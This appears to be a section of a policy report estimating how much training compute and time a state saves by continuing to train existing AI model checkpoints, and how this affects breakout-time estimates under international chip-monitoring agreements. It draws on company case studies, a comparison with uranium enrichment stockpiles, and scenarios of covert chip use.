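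There is some reason to expect these problems in frontier models. Several teams have found drawbacks to long pretraining, using different models and different kinds of later training, and Yano and colleagues saw the effect of the learning rate at 8 billion parameters. Companies also have a reason to pretrain for a long time. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates that a developer that plans to use a lot of inference compute should train a smaller model on far more data than the usual rule recommends. The checkpoints a state can get will therefore often be heavily trained.

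But larger models seem to tolerate more training. Springer and colleagues saw no harm in OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse somewhere above 2,300 tokens per parameter. V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, so if the harm depends on this ratio, V3 is well below the level at which the small model got worse.

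Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' results point the same way. They fitted a law for when loss of plasticity becomes measurable:

number of 5-billion-token tasks = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, excluding those that convert tokens into numbers. The law gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, which is consistent with what Springer and colleagues saw. For 37 billion parameters, the number V3 uses per token, it gives about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3 was pretrained on. This estimate extends the law to models over a hundred times larger than those tested, and nobody knows which parameter count to use for a mixture of experts. The law also predicts only when the decline begins, and the decline was small in most of the models tested.

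Liew and Kato's experiments took about 3,000 GPU-hours in total, roughly a fiftieth of what R1's further training took. They measured loss, and the same reduction in loss can greatly improve one ability while barely changing another. Results from companies, such as Moonshot's work on Kimi K2.5, are better evidence of what happens at frontier scale.

The evidence suggests that long pretraining will only modestly reduce the gains from further data if the model stays the same size. It doesn't support a discount as steep as the one from equivalent pre-training compute. The results of enlarging a frontier model are much more uncertain, and the smaller model's pretraining may not count in full toward the larger one.

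### When to start afresh

Compute already spent on a model isn't a reason to keep using it. A state should compare only the compute that each route still requires. As before, T is the compute needed to reach the target from scratch, here with the old design, and vP is the part of the old training that counts. Continuing takes T − vP. If a new design needs only 1/e of the compute, starting afresh takes T/e, so it is the better choice when

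T / e < T − vP

Suppose a new design halves the compute needed to reach any given capability, and all of the old model's training counts toward the target. If the old model took 1 unit of compute and the target would take 1.25 units with the old design, continuing needs 0.25 units and a fresh start with the new design needs 0.625. For a target of 2 units, both need 1. For a target of 10 units, continuing needs 9 and a fresh start needs only 5. An outdated architecture is therefore a small problem for a state that wants to match the current frontier, but a serious one for a state that wants to go far beyond it.

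Some design changes, however, can be made without training a new model from scratch. DeepSeek gave V3.2 a new attention mechanism through continued pretraining. A new tokeniser or a completely different arrangement of layers would be harder to introduce, because many of the old weights would no longer be useful.

A model that is too small is worth enlarging if the state needs a moderate increase in size and plans a fairly short further training run. Wang and colleagues enlarged their model about fourfold. If the state has the chips for a very long run, or needs a network many times larger, training from scratch is probably safer. More RL on the small model isn't a good substitute, since its performance may level off below the target.

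Poor original data is the hardest problem to judge from outside, since few companies publish what they trained on. If a subject is only missing, continued pretraining can add it. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that a small model can do better in a specialised subject if its developer includes the material in pretraining instead of adding it by fine-tuning. A developer who relies on fine-tuning alone needs a larger model to do as well, which takes more compute every time the model runs. If the state plans to use the system heavily for one kind of work, that extra compute could exceed what it saved on training.

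Training a new model from scratch also takes longer to produce anything useful, because the new model is worse than the existing one until late in its training run. An existing model is usable from the first day and can improve as its training continues. A government with enough chips could continue training an existing model while also training a new one.

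## What companies achieved by building on existing models

Companies routinely continue training existing models. Some start from a competitor's published weights, as a state without strong models of its own would have to. Training DeepSeek's R1 added only about 5 percent to the chip time used for its base model. Later projects added far more, and their results better show how much the extra compute improves a model.

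### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor sells a programming tool in which an AI model reads a user's code, edits it and runs commands. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, its own model for this work, without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Moonshot said in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor was using K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership.

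*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training. Cursor first compared K2.5 with two other open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It tested their programming knowledge, their ability to track a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. K2.5 scored highest on knowledge, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest on the other two tests. Cursor chose K2.5 because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems. Cursor ignored benchmarks of how well the models work as programming agents, because RL can change those scores drastically.

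Cursor then continued K2.5's pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, extended its context window to 256,000 tokens, and briefly fine-tuned it. After that, Cursor trained the model with RL on tasks that imitated real sessions in its product and used the same tools. To test whether the extra pretraining helped, Cursor made three versions of a smaller Qwen model, each with a different amount of it, and gave them all the same RL training. The versions that predicted Cursor's code better also earned higher rewards after RL. Three versions is a small sample, but the result agrees with the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues.

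For Composer 1.5, Cursor used about 20 times as much RL compute as for Composer 1, and the score on CursorBench, its own benchmark, rose from 38.0 to 44.2. For Composer 2, Cursor chose a new base model and added continued pretraining before RL, and the score rose to 61.3. RL on the old base may have been approaching its limit. But the tasks and methods also changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the jump came from the better starting point.

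How close Composer 2 came to the frontier depends on the test. On CursorBench, it beat Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and came close to GPT-5.4 (63.9), while K2.5 scored only 36.0. On Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.7. GPT-5.4 scored 66.5 when Cursor tested it, but OpenAI reported 75.1 with its own harness, the software through which a model uses its tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, also public, Composer 2 scored 73.7, well above the 65.1 that Cursor measured for K2.5 but barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot reports. Part of Composer 2's gain therefore comes from learning to work with Cursor's tools, which is valuable to Cursor's customers but wouldn't give a state much general capability.

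The technical report gives no compute totals. In a post reproduced by Dataconomy, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. Cursor's own training (Q) therefore used about three times as much compute as the base (P), and starting from K2.5 saved about 25 percent of the total. If K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, Cursor's training took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a hundred times the RL compute of the larger Thomson model.

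Robinson was answering critics, so he had a reason to stress Cursor's share. He also didn't say whether he measured that share in FLOP, chip-hours or money. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining. If Cursor used three-quarters of the chip-hours but its chips did a third as much arithmetic per hour, it did half of the total arithmetic. A reasonable reading is that Cursor's training was at least comparable in size to the original run.

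Composer 2.5, which followed later that spring, started from the same K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor says that 85 percent of the model's compute went into additional training, leaving 15 percent for the base. If Cursor counted the same way both times, its own training nearly doubled, from 3 to 5.7 times the compute of the base. According to handyai's *Model Drop*, the model also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. On a newer version of CursorBench it scored 63.2, between two settings of Claude Opus 4.7 (61.6 and 64.8) and ahead of GPT-5.5 at its default setting (59.2). This result has some outside support, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding index run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

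Cursor's training job for Composer 2 used GPUs in three regions, and Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, generated the attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every step, Cursor sent those clusters only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A state could therefore spread this kind of RL over several data centres, as long as one of them had enough chips to update the weights.

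### INTELLECT-3

In a much smaller project, Prime Intellect, an American start-up, further trained the published base model of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them per token. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), a report with 22 named authors, describes two months of fine-tuning and RL on 512 Nvidia H200 chips. If the chips ran continuously, the total was about 740,000 GPU-hours, including trial runs, or five times what DeepSeek used for R1's further training.

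The fine-tuning was unusually large. Its first stage used about 217 billion tokens, drawn mainly from reasoning generated by an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. Prime Intellect therefore reused DeepSeek's RL as well as Z.ai's pretraining. The RL stage ran on 480 chips, of which 352 generated attempts and 128 updated the weights. Each step took about 25 minutes, and would have taken more than twice as long if the software had waited for every attempt to finish before loading new weights.

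Z.ai had also post-trained the same base, which makes for an unusually clean comparison.

| Benchmark | Z.ai's version | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 73.9 | 81.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.3 | 14.6 |

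Prime Intellect got clearly better results in mathematics and programming by further training a model that another team had already finished. The gains on the two hardest knowledge tests were only about one point. Scores were still rising when Prime Intellect stopped training, so this base model could reach higher scores than the table shows.

But INTELLECT-3 was far below the frontier. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on that model, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released at about the same time as INTELLECT-3, at 91.9 on GPQA Diamond and 37.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. Those scores are 17 and 23 points higher than INTELLECT-3's, and differences in test settings could hardly explain gaps that large. Two months of work made a small model one of the best of its size, but a state would need to start from a larger model to catch up with the frontier.

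### From Kimi K2 to K2.5

Moonshot's K2.5 is the clearest case of continued pretraining on a very large scale. The company's earlier model K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion per token, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. For K2.5, released in January 2026, Moonshot took a checkpoint from near the end of that training and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images. It then used 0.7 trillion more to teach the model to handle longer documents and video.

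Pretraining K2 on 15 trillion tokens took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using the standard estimate of 6 × active parameters × tokens, or 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²). The second run took slightly more, about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so K2's pretraining accounts for about 49 percent of the combined pretraining compute. Its share of total training compute is lower once RL is included, but Moonshot hasn't said how much RL it added, so the exact share is unknown.

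These runs also test whether a heavily trained model stops learning. K2.5 was trained on about 960 tokens per active parameter, more than twice as many as V3. It beat K2 Thinking, the earlier reasoning model built from K2, by 1.6 to 7.6 points on all seven reasoning benchmarks that Moonshot compares. On six of the seven, it also used fewer tokens or about the same number. Even if the model had lost some plasticity, it could still benefit from a second run as long as the first. But Moonshot also changed the post-training and didn't train a model from random weights on all 30 trillion tokens for comparison, so the results can't establish how much each FLOP of the original training contributed to K2.5's performance.

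A smaller experiment by Moonshot gives some idea of how much performance suffers when a subject is added late. Moonshot trained models on the same total amounts of text and images but introduced the images at different points. Models trained on images from the start did best. Scores were up to 3.1 points lower when images were added halfway through, as they were for K2.5, and up to 4.8 points lower when they were added in the last fifth. Images added later also had to make up a larger share of the remaining training data, so timing may not be the only cause. Still, the drop in scores is small compared with the effort of repeating a whole pretraining run.

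Cheng and colleagues found that RL on one subject can make a model worse at others, but Moonshot's RL on images raised scores on three text benchmarks by about 2 points each.

Moonshot compared K2.5 with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. With tools, K2.5 beat all three on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 50.2 against 45.8 for the best of them. It trailed Opus 4.5 on two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (76.8 to 80.9) and Terminal-Bench (50.8 to 59.3). In a test of factual recall, it scored 36.9, against 72.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's index places K2.5 just behind GPT-5, which came out five months earlier. So doubling the pretraining of an existing model and adding new RL brought Moonshot close to the frontier of the previous summer.

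### OpenAI's reasoning models and GPT-5

OpenAI's reasoning models are the best evidence on whether further training can advance the frontier, because OpenAI was already ahead when it introduced them, while Moonshot and Cursor were catching up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported in 2025 that o1 and o3 were built on the same base model as GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. OpenAI has published little about which base each model uses. If the report is right, the company advanced the frontier twice without a new pretraining run, and the second advance used ten times the training compute of the first but took only four months.

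OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it was the first numbered GPT to use less compute in its final training run than its predecessor. GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, was a very large model with little RL, and probably began as an attempt at GPT-5. OpenAI then got better results on tasks such as programming and search by doing more post-training on a smaller model.

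As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes round figures of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining and $2 million for its post-training. It estimates that the new reasoning methods let a model perform equally well with about a tenth of the pretraining. OpenAI could then match GPT-4.5 with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training, cutting the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. The factor of ten comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. GPT-5 probably cost more to develop overall than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI ran more experiments.

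OpenAI could in principle have applied the same RL to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. With a larger model, each attempt at a practice task and each experiment to find good settings takes longer and uses more compute. OpenAI also needed more practice tasks than it had. It was under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were ahead in programming and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered.

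The largest base checkpoint in a company's files may have the most potential, but a state with only a few months might get a useful result sooner from a smaller one. OpenAI chose the smaller option under commercial pressure, and a state that feared discovery would face similar pressure.

### When developers pay for a new base

Epoch AI didn't expect this to last, because RL was growing too fast to remain a small part of total training compute. In September 2025 it predicted that the next flagship, GPT-6, would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It said a shortage of good pretraining data or RL tasks might prevent that increase.

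The prediction probably held, based on a rough calculation from Jensen Huang's figure of more than 100,000 Nvidia chips for GPT-6 Astra. If 100,000 chips each ran at 35 percent of a B200's peak speed, they would perform about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. They would pass Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 in ten days and reach about six times that estimate in two months. Huang's figure doesn't cover how long the chips ran or how much of the work was pretraining, so it is evidence of a much larger training effort but only weak evidence of a new base model.

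A jump in capability doesn't prove that a model has a new base. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both made large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, but more reinforcement learning on an older base could in principle have the same effect, as it did for o3 in mathematics and programming.

Cursor announced alongside Composer 2.5 that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. The partners have access to Colossus 2, a data centre that they describe as having the equivalent of a million H100s. Training K2.5, the base model, accounted for 15 percent of Composer 2.5's total compute. If "ten times" refers to Composer 2.5, the compute used to train K2.5 would equal 1.5 percent of the new model's total.

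Companies also have reasons other than compute to train a new model from scratch. Cursor's researchers think that Composer 2 is probably smaller than closed models of similar ability and that its architecture could be improved considerably. Size and architecture are hard to change in a finished model, so a company that builds on another's published weights has to accept the ones it is given. Robinson had also said in March that Cursor would do its own full pretraining in future.

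However, training a new base model doesn't guarantee progress. A model that took less compute soon replaced GPT-4.5. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4 but, according to Epoch AI, didn't clearly outperform the best models from other companies. Both models date from 2025, when a small amount of RL could still produce large gains.

| Model and date | Starting point | What the developer added | Result against the frontier of the time | What remains undisclosed |
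|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3, late 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air base | Up to 740,000 H200-hours, including trials | Far behind, though strong for its size | Compute of the final run alone |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | About 3 times the base's compute, by Cursor's account | Close in programming, less so on public benchmarks | Total compute, and how Cursor counted it |
| Composer 2.5, spring 2026 | Kimi K2.5 again | About 5.7 times the base's compute, by Cursor's account | Close to the best in programming | Training data and total compute |
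| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K2, near the end of pretraining | 15.7 trillion tokens, slightly more than the first run, plus RL | About five months behind overall | RL compute |
| o3, 2025 | Reportedly the same base as o1 | Ten times o1's training compute, probably in RL | Moved the frontier | The base, and compute in FLOP |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | A smaller model than GPT-4.5 | Much more post-training | Moved the frontier | The base, and compute in FLOP |
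| GPT-4.5, early 2025 | New base | Very large pretraining run | Soon overtaken by GPT-5 | Compute in FLOP |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | New base | More than 3 times GPT-4's compute | Not clearly ahead | Why more compute achieved so little |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not public | More than 100,000 Nvidia chips | At the frontier | Length of the run and share of pretraining |
| Cursor and SpaceXAI's model, announced spring 2026 | New base | Ten times as much total compute | No result at the announcement | Size and date |

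### What the record leaves out

The cases in the table are probably better than average, because a firm that spent two months on RL and gained nothing would have little reason to publish a report. The reports do describe some failures. Senghaas and colleagues found that the training software and the generating software could calculate significantly different probabilities from the same weights, which can crash a run several days in. At Cursor, a faster but less exact way of rounding numbers made training break down after about a hundred steps. Both teams found the cause and carried on. A government team new to the work might take much longer, and a count of FLOP would not show the delay.

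The tests also favour programming and mathematics. Cursor had the further advantage that it could base training tasks on the work of its own customers and engineers, and it ran a copy of its product's servers so that training would match real use. A state that wanted a model for military planning would have nothing similar at first. Composer 2 is therefore weak evidence of how fast a state could improve a model at work that is hard to score. Cursor's published results also do not show whether the model got worse at other subjects.

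Companies behind the frontier could also learn from other developers' more advanced models, as Prime Intellect could by training on R1's reasoning. Moonshot used answers from its own earlier models. A country at the frontier can do what Moonshot did, but it has no more advanced model from another developer to train on.

In other respects, these companies' results may understate what a state could do. Cursor penalised its model for taking too long over easy requests, because customers dislike waiting. In an experiment on K2 Thinking, Moonshot alternated normal RL with rounds that rewarded short answers. This shortened answers by 25 to 30 percent with little loss of performance. A state that wanted the best possible answers to a few hundred questions could skip such measures and pay a great deal for each answer. It could also run a model too expensive to sell. Prime Intellect stopped training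 while scores were still rising, and a state with more chips could have continued.

Companies continue training an old model when they expect this to be cheaper than starting a new one, so the table has few examples of anyone continuing well past the point where it made commercial sense. A state might do that if starting a new model would take too long.

### Which targets the record supports

The evidence that continued training can reach the first target, the current frontier, is fairly good for programming. Cursor reached or nearly reached it starting from a model that anyone can download, although it seems to have used several times the base model's compute. The evidence is weaker for general capability, since K2.5 was about five months behind the frontier after doubling its pretraining. A state that already had a base model as good as the leaders' would have less catching up to do, but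 no case in the table tests this.

The evidence for the second target, moving modestly past the frontier, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. o3 and probably GPT-5 show that a leading developer can reach it without a larger pretraining run. But RL then took up a small part of OpenAI's compute, so the company could afford to increase it tenfold. A state that takes over a model that has already had heavy RL training can't count on making the same gains at the same cost.

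No company has publicly reached the third target, a qualitatively more capable system, by continuing to train an old model. The spending on GPT-6 Astra and the plans of Cursor and SpaceXAI suggest that developers expect large advances to take several times more compute than their last models did. At Cursor's ratio, starting from an existing checkpoint would save less than a week of a year-long run, even if all of its training counted toward the new model.

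## Turning saved compute into an estimate of breakout time

Written out in days, the compute-only estimate of breakout time is

days = FLOP needed / (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Suppose the target model takes 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train from scratch and the state has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 30 percent utilisation, the chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds), so the training takes about 234 days.

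The number of chips in China is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. The legal and domestic chips therefore come to about 1.2 million, and the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. For a project that used every chip in the country, smuggling alone makes the breakout estimate uncertain by a factor of nearly two. Smuggling matters more for a hidden project, because inspectors are least likely to have smuggled chips on a list, and the 100,000 chips in the example are less than a sixth of the median smuggling estimate.

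Even with a perfect chip count, the 234 days leave out any checkpoint the state already has.

### Centrifuges and stockpiles

Nuclear negotiators dealt with a similar problem. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches reactor grade. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel is usually 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. From every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant that lost no uranium-235 would have to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 percent, and only another 167 to reach 90 percent.

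Engineers measure this work in separative work units, using a function of the concentration x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

work = product × V(x_product) + waste × V(x_waste) − feed × V(x_feed)

The amounts of product, waste and feed are in kilograms. If the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium takes 193 units. The table shows how much of this work remains when the starting material is already enriched.

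| Starting material | Kilograms needed | Work remaining | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 218 | 193 units | None |
| 3.67% | 27 | 69 units | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 18 units | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 4.5 units | 98% |

The 2015 deal therefore limited Iran's stockpile as well as its centrifuges. Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges and keep up to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. That much gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, but making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade material would take about 665. If the deal had limited only the centrifuges, Iran could have built up the full 665 kilograms and cut its breakout time by 64 percent without adding a centrifuge.

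In this comparison, chips correspond to centrifuges and checkpoints to the stockpile. If pretraining supplies 5 × 10²⁶ of the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example, a state with the base model starts with 83 percent of the computation done, by the formula P / (P + Q). A chip limit that ignores checkpoints leaves out this completed work, just as a centrifuge limit does if it ignores the stockpile.

### Where the comparison fails

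Before the deal took effect, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could weigh what was left. But a company that deletes a checkpoint can't prove that nobody kept a copy.

Training from a checkpoint leaves the original file intact, so a state can start five different RL runs from one checkpoint and keep the best result. A failed run takes time and chips, but the state can try again from the same file. By contrast, a state with 665 kilograms of low-enriched uranium has enough for one bomb, and it may have to start again if it ruins a batch.

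An existing model can also help build its successor, whereas low-enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. This help probably saves more engineering time than computing time, at least until the model finds methods that need less compute.

Nobody knows how much more training a checkpoint needs to reach a target capability, which is the most serious difference from uranium enrichment when estimating breakout time. For uranium, the separative work formula gives the remaining work to within a few percent. RL on an existing model may level off below the target, in which case no amount of it is enough. An estimate in days therefore makes sense only if the analyst has some separate reason to think the model can reach the target.

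FLOPs also convert to time less consistently than units of separative work do. A centrifuge takes about as long to do a unit of separative work at 4 percent enrichment as at 60 percent, but a chip can take several times as long to complete a FLOP of RL as a FLOP of pretraining.

### The same FLOP take longer in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the whole text is available in advance, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together. In RL, the model has to write each attempt one token at a time. The chip reads the weights from memory for every new token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time. Engineers process many attempts together to reduce this waste, but some attempts finish early and leave chips idle while others continue. Chips may also have to wait for a grader to run a program or for a tool to respond.

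The effect on the worked example is large. The state has the same 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the target needs 10²⁶ FLOP of RL on top of the pretraining.

| Stage | FLOP | Utilisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 195 days |
| RL, efficient | 10²⁶ | 15% | 78 days |
| RL, inefficient | 10²⁶ | 5% | 234 days |

Starting from the base model saves 83 percent of the FLOP but only 71 percent of the time if RL runs at 15 percent utilisation, and 45 percent if it runs at 5 percent. In general,

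share of chip time saved = P / (P + Q × u_P / u_Q)

where u_P is the utilisation in pretraining and u_Q the utilisation in RL. At 15 percent, each FLOP of RL takes as long as two FLOP of pretraining. At 5 percent, it takes as long as six.

At 5 percent utilisation, the RL takes 234 days, the same as the first estimate for training the whole model from scratch. That estimate contained two errors that happen to cancel. It ignored the checkpoint, which made breakout look six times slower, and it used the pretraining utilisation for RL, which made breakout look six times faster. An analyst who corrected only the first error would get 39 days.

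The utilisation values come from the ranges that Denain and Wu used to estimate training costs. Their main text and appendix give different ranges for RL. The RL in the example takes 59 days at 20 percent utilisation, the high end of the main text's range, and more than three years at 1 percent, the low end of the appendix's range.

Figures from DeepSeek support the appendix's range. Dividing the corrected estimate of R1-Zero's RL compute by what its chips could have done at peak speed gives a utilisation of about 2 to 4 percent. The same calculation for V3's pretraining gives about 35 percent. But R1-Zero was an early experiment, and software for RL has improved since. The compute figures for the larger Thomson model, from 2026, assume utilisation of 35 and 56 percent for its two RL stages. If those figures count only arithmetic that training needs, the gap in utilisation between RL and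 pretraining can nearly disappear. A state with the best published software might still get lower utilisation, because tasks that involve tools and long waits are harder to run efficiently than mathematics problems.

An analyst also has to use the same peak speed throughout. Some developers train in 8-bit arithmetic, for which Denain and Wu set the chip's peak at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about 1.5 times the 16-bit figure. If the analyst measures utilisation against one peak and multiplies it by the other, the estimated number of days will be wrong.

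### What compute doesn't buy

With 2 million chips, close to Epoch AI's figure for the whole of China, the formula says the efficient RL run would take four days. It almost certainly wouldn't. Each update to the weights changes the model that makes the next set of attempts, so the steps have to run mostly in sequence. The run can't be shorter than

steps × (time for the longest attempt + grading + updating the weights)

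More chips let the model make more attempts at once, but don't make it generate a single attempt much faster. If it generates 100 tokens a second, a 32,000-token attempt takes a little over five minutes, and 1,000 training steps take at least 3.7 days. With million-token attempts, which a research task might need, 1,000 steps take at least 116 days. If each attempt includes an eight-hour experiment, 1,000 steps take 333 days.

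Real step times vary about as much as these examples do. INTELLECT-3's steps took about 25 minutes each. At that pace, the 10,400 steps R1-Zero needed would take 181 days. R1-Zero's own attempts were mostly shorter, and on 512 chips its 101,000 GPU-hours would have taken about eight days, or just over a minute per step.

Engineers can relax the sequence, as Prime Intellect did, by letting a slightly old version of the model make some of the attempts. If the versions differ too much, the model learns from attempts it would no longer make, and training can become unstable. Engineers can also use extra chips to make each step larger in the hope of needing fewer steps, although the benefit shrinks as the steps grow. More chips therefore shorten breakout time only up to a point, after which the length of the tasks limits how fast training can go.

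Practice tasks and graders also take time to build. In a project that starts from random weights, engineers can build them during pretraining. A state that starts from a finished base model skips pretraining, so its chips may sit idle while engineers do this work. This is one reason the time saved is smaller than the pretraining time.

Failed runs and trials are harder to estimate, but one guide is the small share of R&D compute spending that Denain and Wu attribute to final runs. Developers pay for a chip by the hour whether it is busy or idle, so this share converts more directly to chip time than to FLOP. If the state needed as much experimentation per final run as MiniMax, the 78 days of RL would become 345 days of chip time, or 813 days at OpenAI's ratio. Both figures are too high for a state that repeats a known recipe, because the companies' spending also covered failed ideas and later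 models. But a state that allows no time for trials is assuming that a new team will get a very large run right the first time.

A willing company could finish the handover in a day, but it can take months if the company's engineers leave or if the state insists on moving everything to its own data centres. The training code may need changes before it runs well there.

### A low, central and high estimate

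The three estimates below are for 100,000 H100-equivalents and 10²⁶ FLOP of RL. The utilisation values fall within the main-text range from Denain and Wu. The other values are assumptions chosen to show how the parts combine, and an analyst with better information should replace them. The last column shows how much the central estimate changes when one input goes from its low to its high value and the rest stay fixed.

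| Input | Low | Central | High | Central estimate if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | 2 days | 14 days | 60 days | 208 to 266 days |
| Building environments before RL starts | None | 30 days | 90 days | 190 to 280 days |
| Utilisation in RL | 15% | 10% | 5% | 161 to 395 days |
| Extra chip time for trials and failed runs | 10% | 50% | 100% | 173 to 278 days |
| Total | 88 days | 220 days | 618 days | |

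The central total is the sum of 14 days for handover, 30 days for building environments, and 117 days of RL, plus half as much RL time again for trials. The low estimate applies if the company cooperates fully and provides its environments and engineers, while the high estimate applies if the company resists and a new team has to build its own tasks.

Of the four inputs, utilisation changes the result most, but the table holds the amount of RL fixed, and the analyst knows least about that number. If the target needs only half as much RL, equal to 10 percent of the pretraining compute, the central estimate falls to 132 days. If it needs as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the estimate rises to 922 days. The amount of RL therefore changes the result more than any other input, unless utilisation falls as low as the 1 percent in Denain and Wu's appendix. Handover and environments matter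 mainly to a state with many chips or a nearby target, because its RL run is short.

Doubling the number of chips halves the RL time, as doubling utilisation does. If an inspector learned that the state had 200,000 chips instead of 100,000, the estimate would fall from 220 days to 132. It wouldn't halve, because the first 44 days don't depend on the number of chips.

With the central inputs, starting from scratch would take about 385 days if engineers built the environments during the 195 days of pretraining. The checkpoint saves 165 of those days, or 43 percent, which is useful but far less than its 83 percent share of the FLOP. The 385 days exclude failed pretraining runs, and counting them would increase the time the checkpoint saves.

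The totals exclude the time needed to test and deploy the finished model. They also depend on RL working on this base. If performance levels off after 100 days, the state has to choose a different base or method and repeat much of the sequence.

### Why a hidden project might need a decade

Other estimates are far longer. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends a course of action called Plan A rather than claiming to predict what will happen. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country moves its chips to data centres that the other can inspect.

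Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary by a contributor to the scenario, reports the scenario's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors would find the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid the remaining 1.5 percent and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be more than a decade away.

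In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and AI research and development uses around half of them. Critics have found it odd that the covert project would take ten years to reach superintelligence when, without the agreement, the remaining work would have taken about a year.

If the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, four times the chips make research twice as fast. The covert project has a two-hundredth of the chips that the world was using for AI research, so it would work about 14 times more slowly and need about 14 years to make one year's progress. If the fairer comparison is with a single leading company that has 30 times the project's chips, the project would need about five and a half years. This rough calculation shows that a decade is plausible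 under common assumptions and that the result depends on the comparison chosen, though the AI Futures Project made its estimate differently.

The same 500,000 chips would complete the RL run in the worked example in 23 days at 10 percent utilisation. Plan A's estimate of a decade is much longer because the covert project has to make new discoveries, while the RL run only adds to a model by a known method. An old checkpoint contributes a small share of what the covert project needs. Plan A's estimate is therefore evidence about the third target, a qualitatively more capable system, and shouldn't reassure anyone about the first.

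Hidden chips also become more useful as methods improve. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the reasons not to let a pause run for many decades. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after five years 1.5 percent of the chips could do what 48 percent could do at the start. The scenario includes measures to slow such improvements, and its estimated breakout time depends on those measures working.

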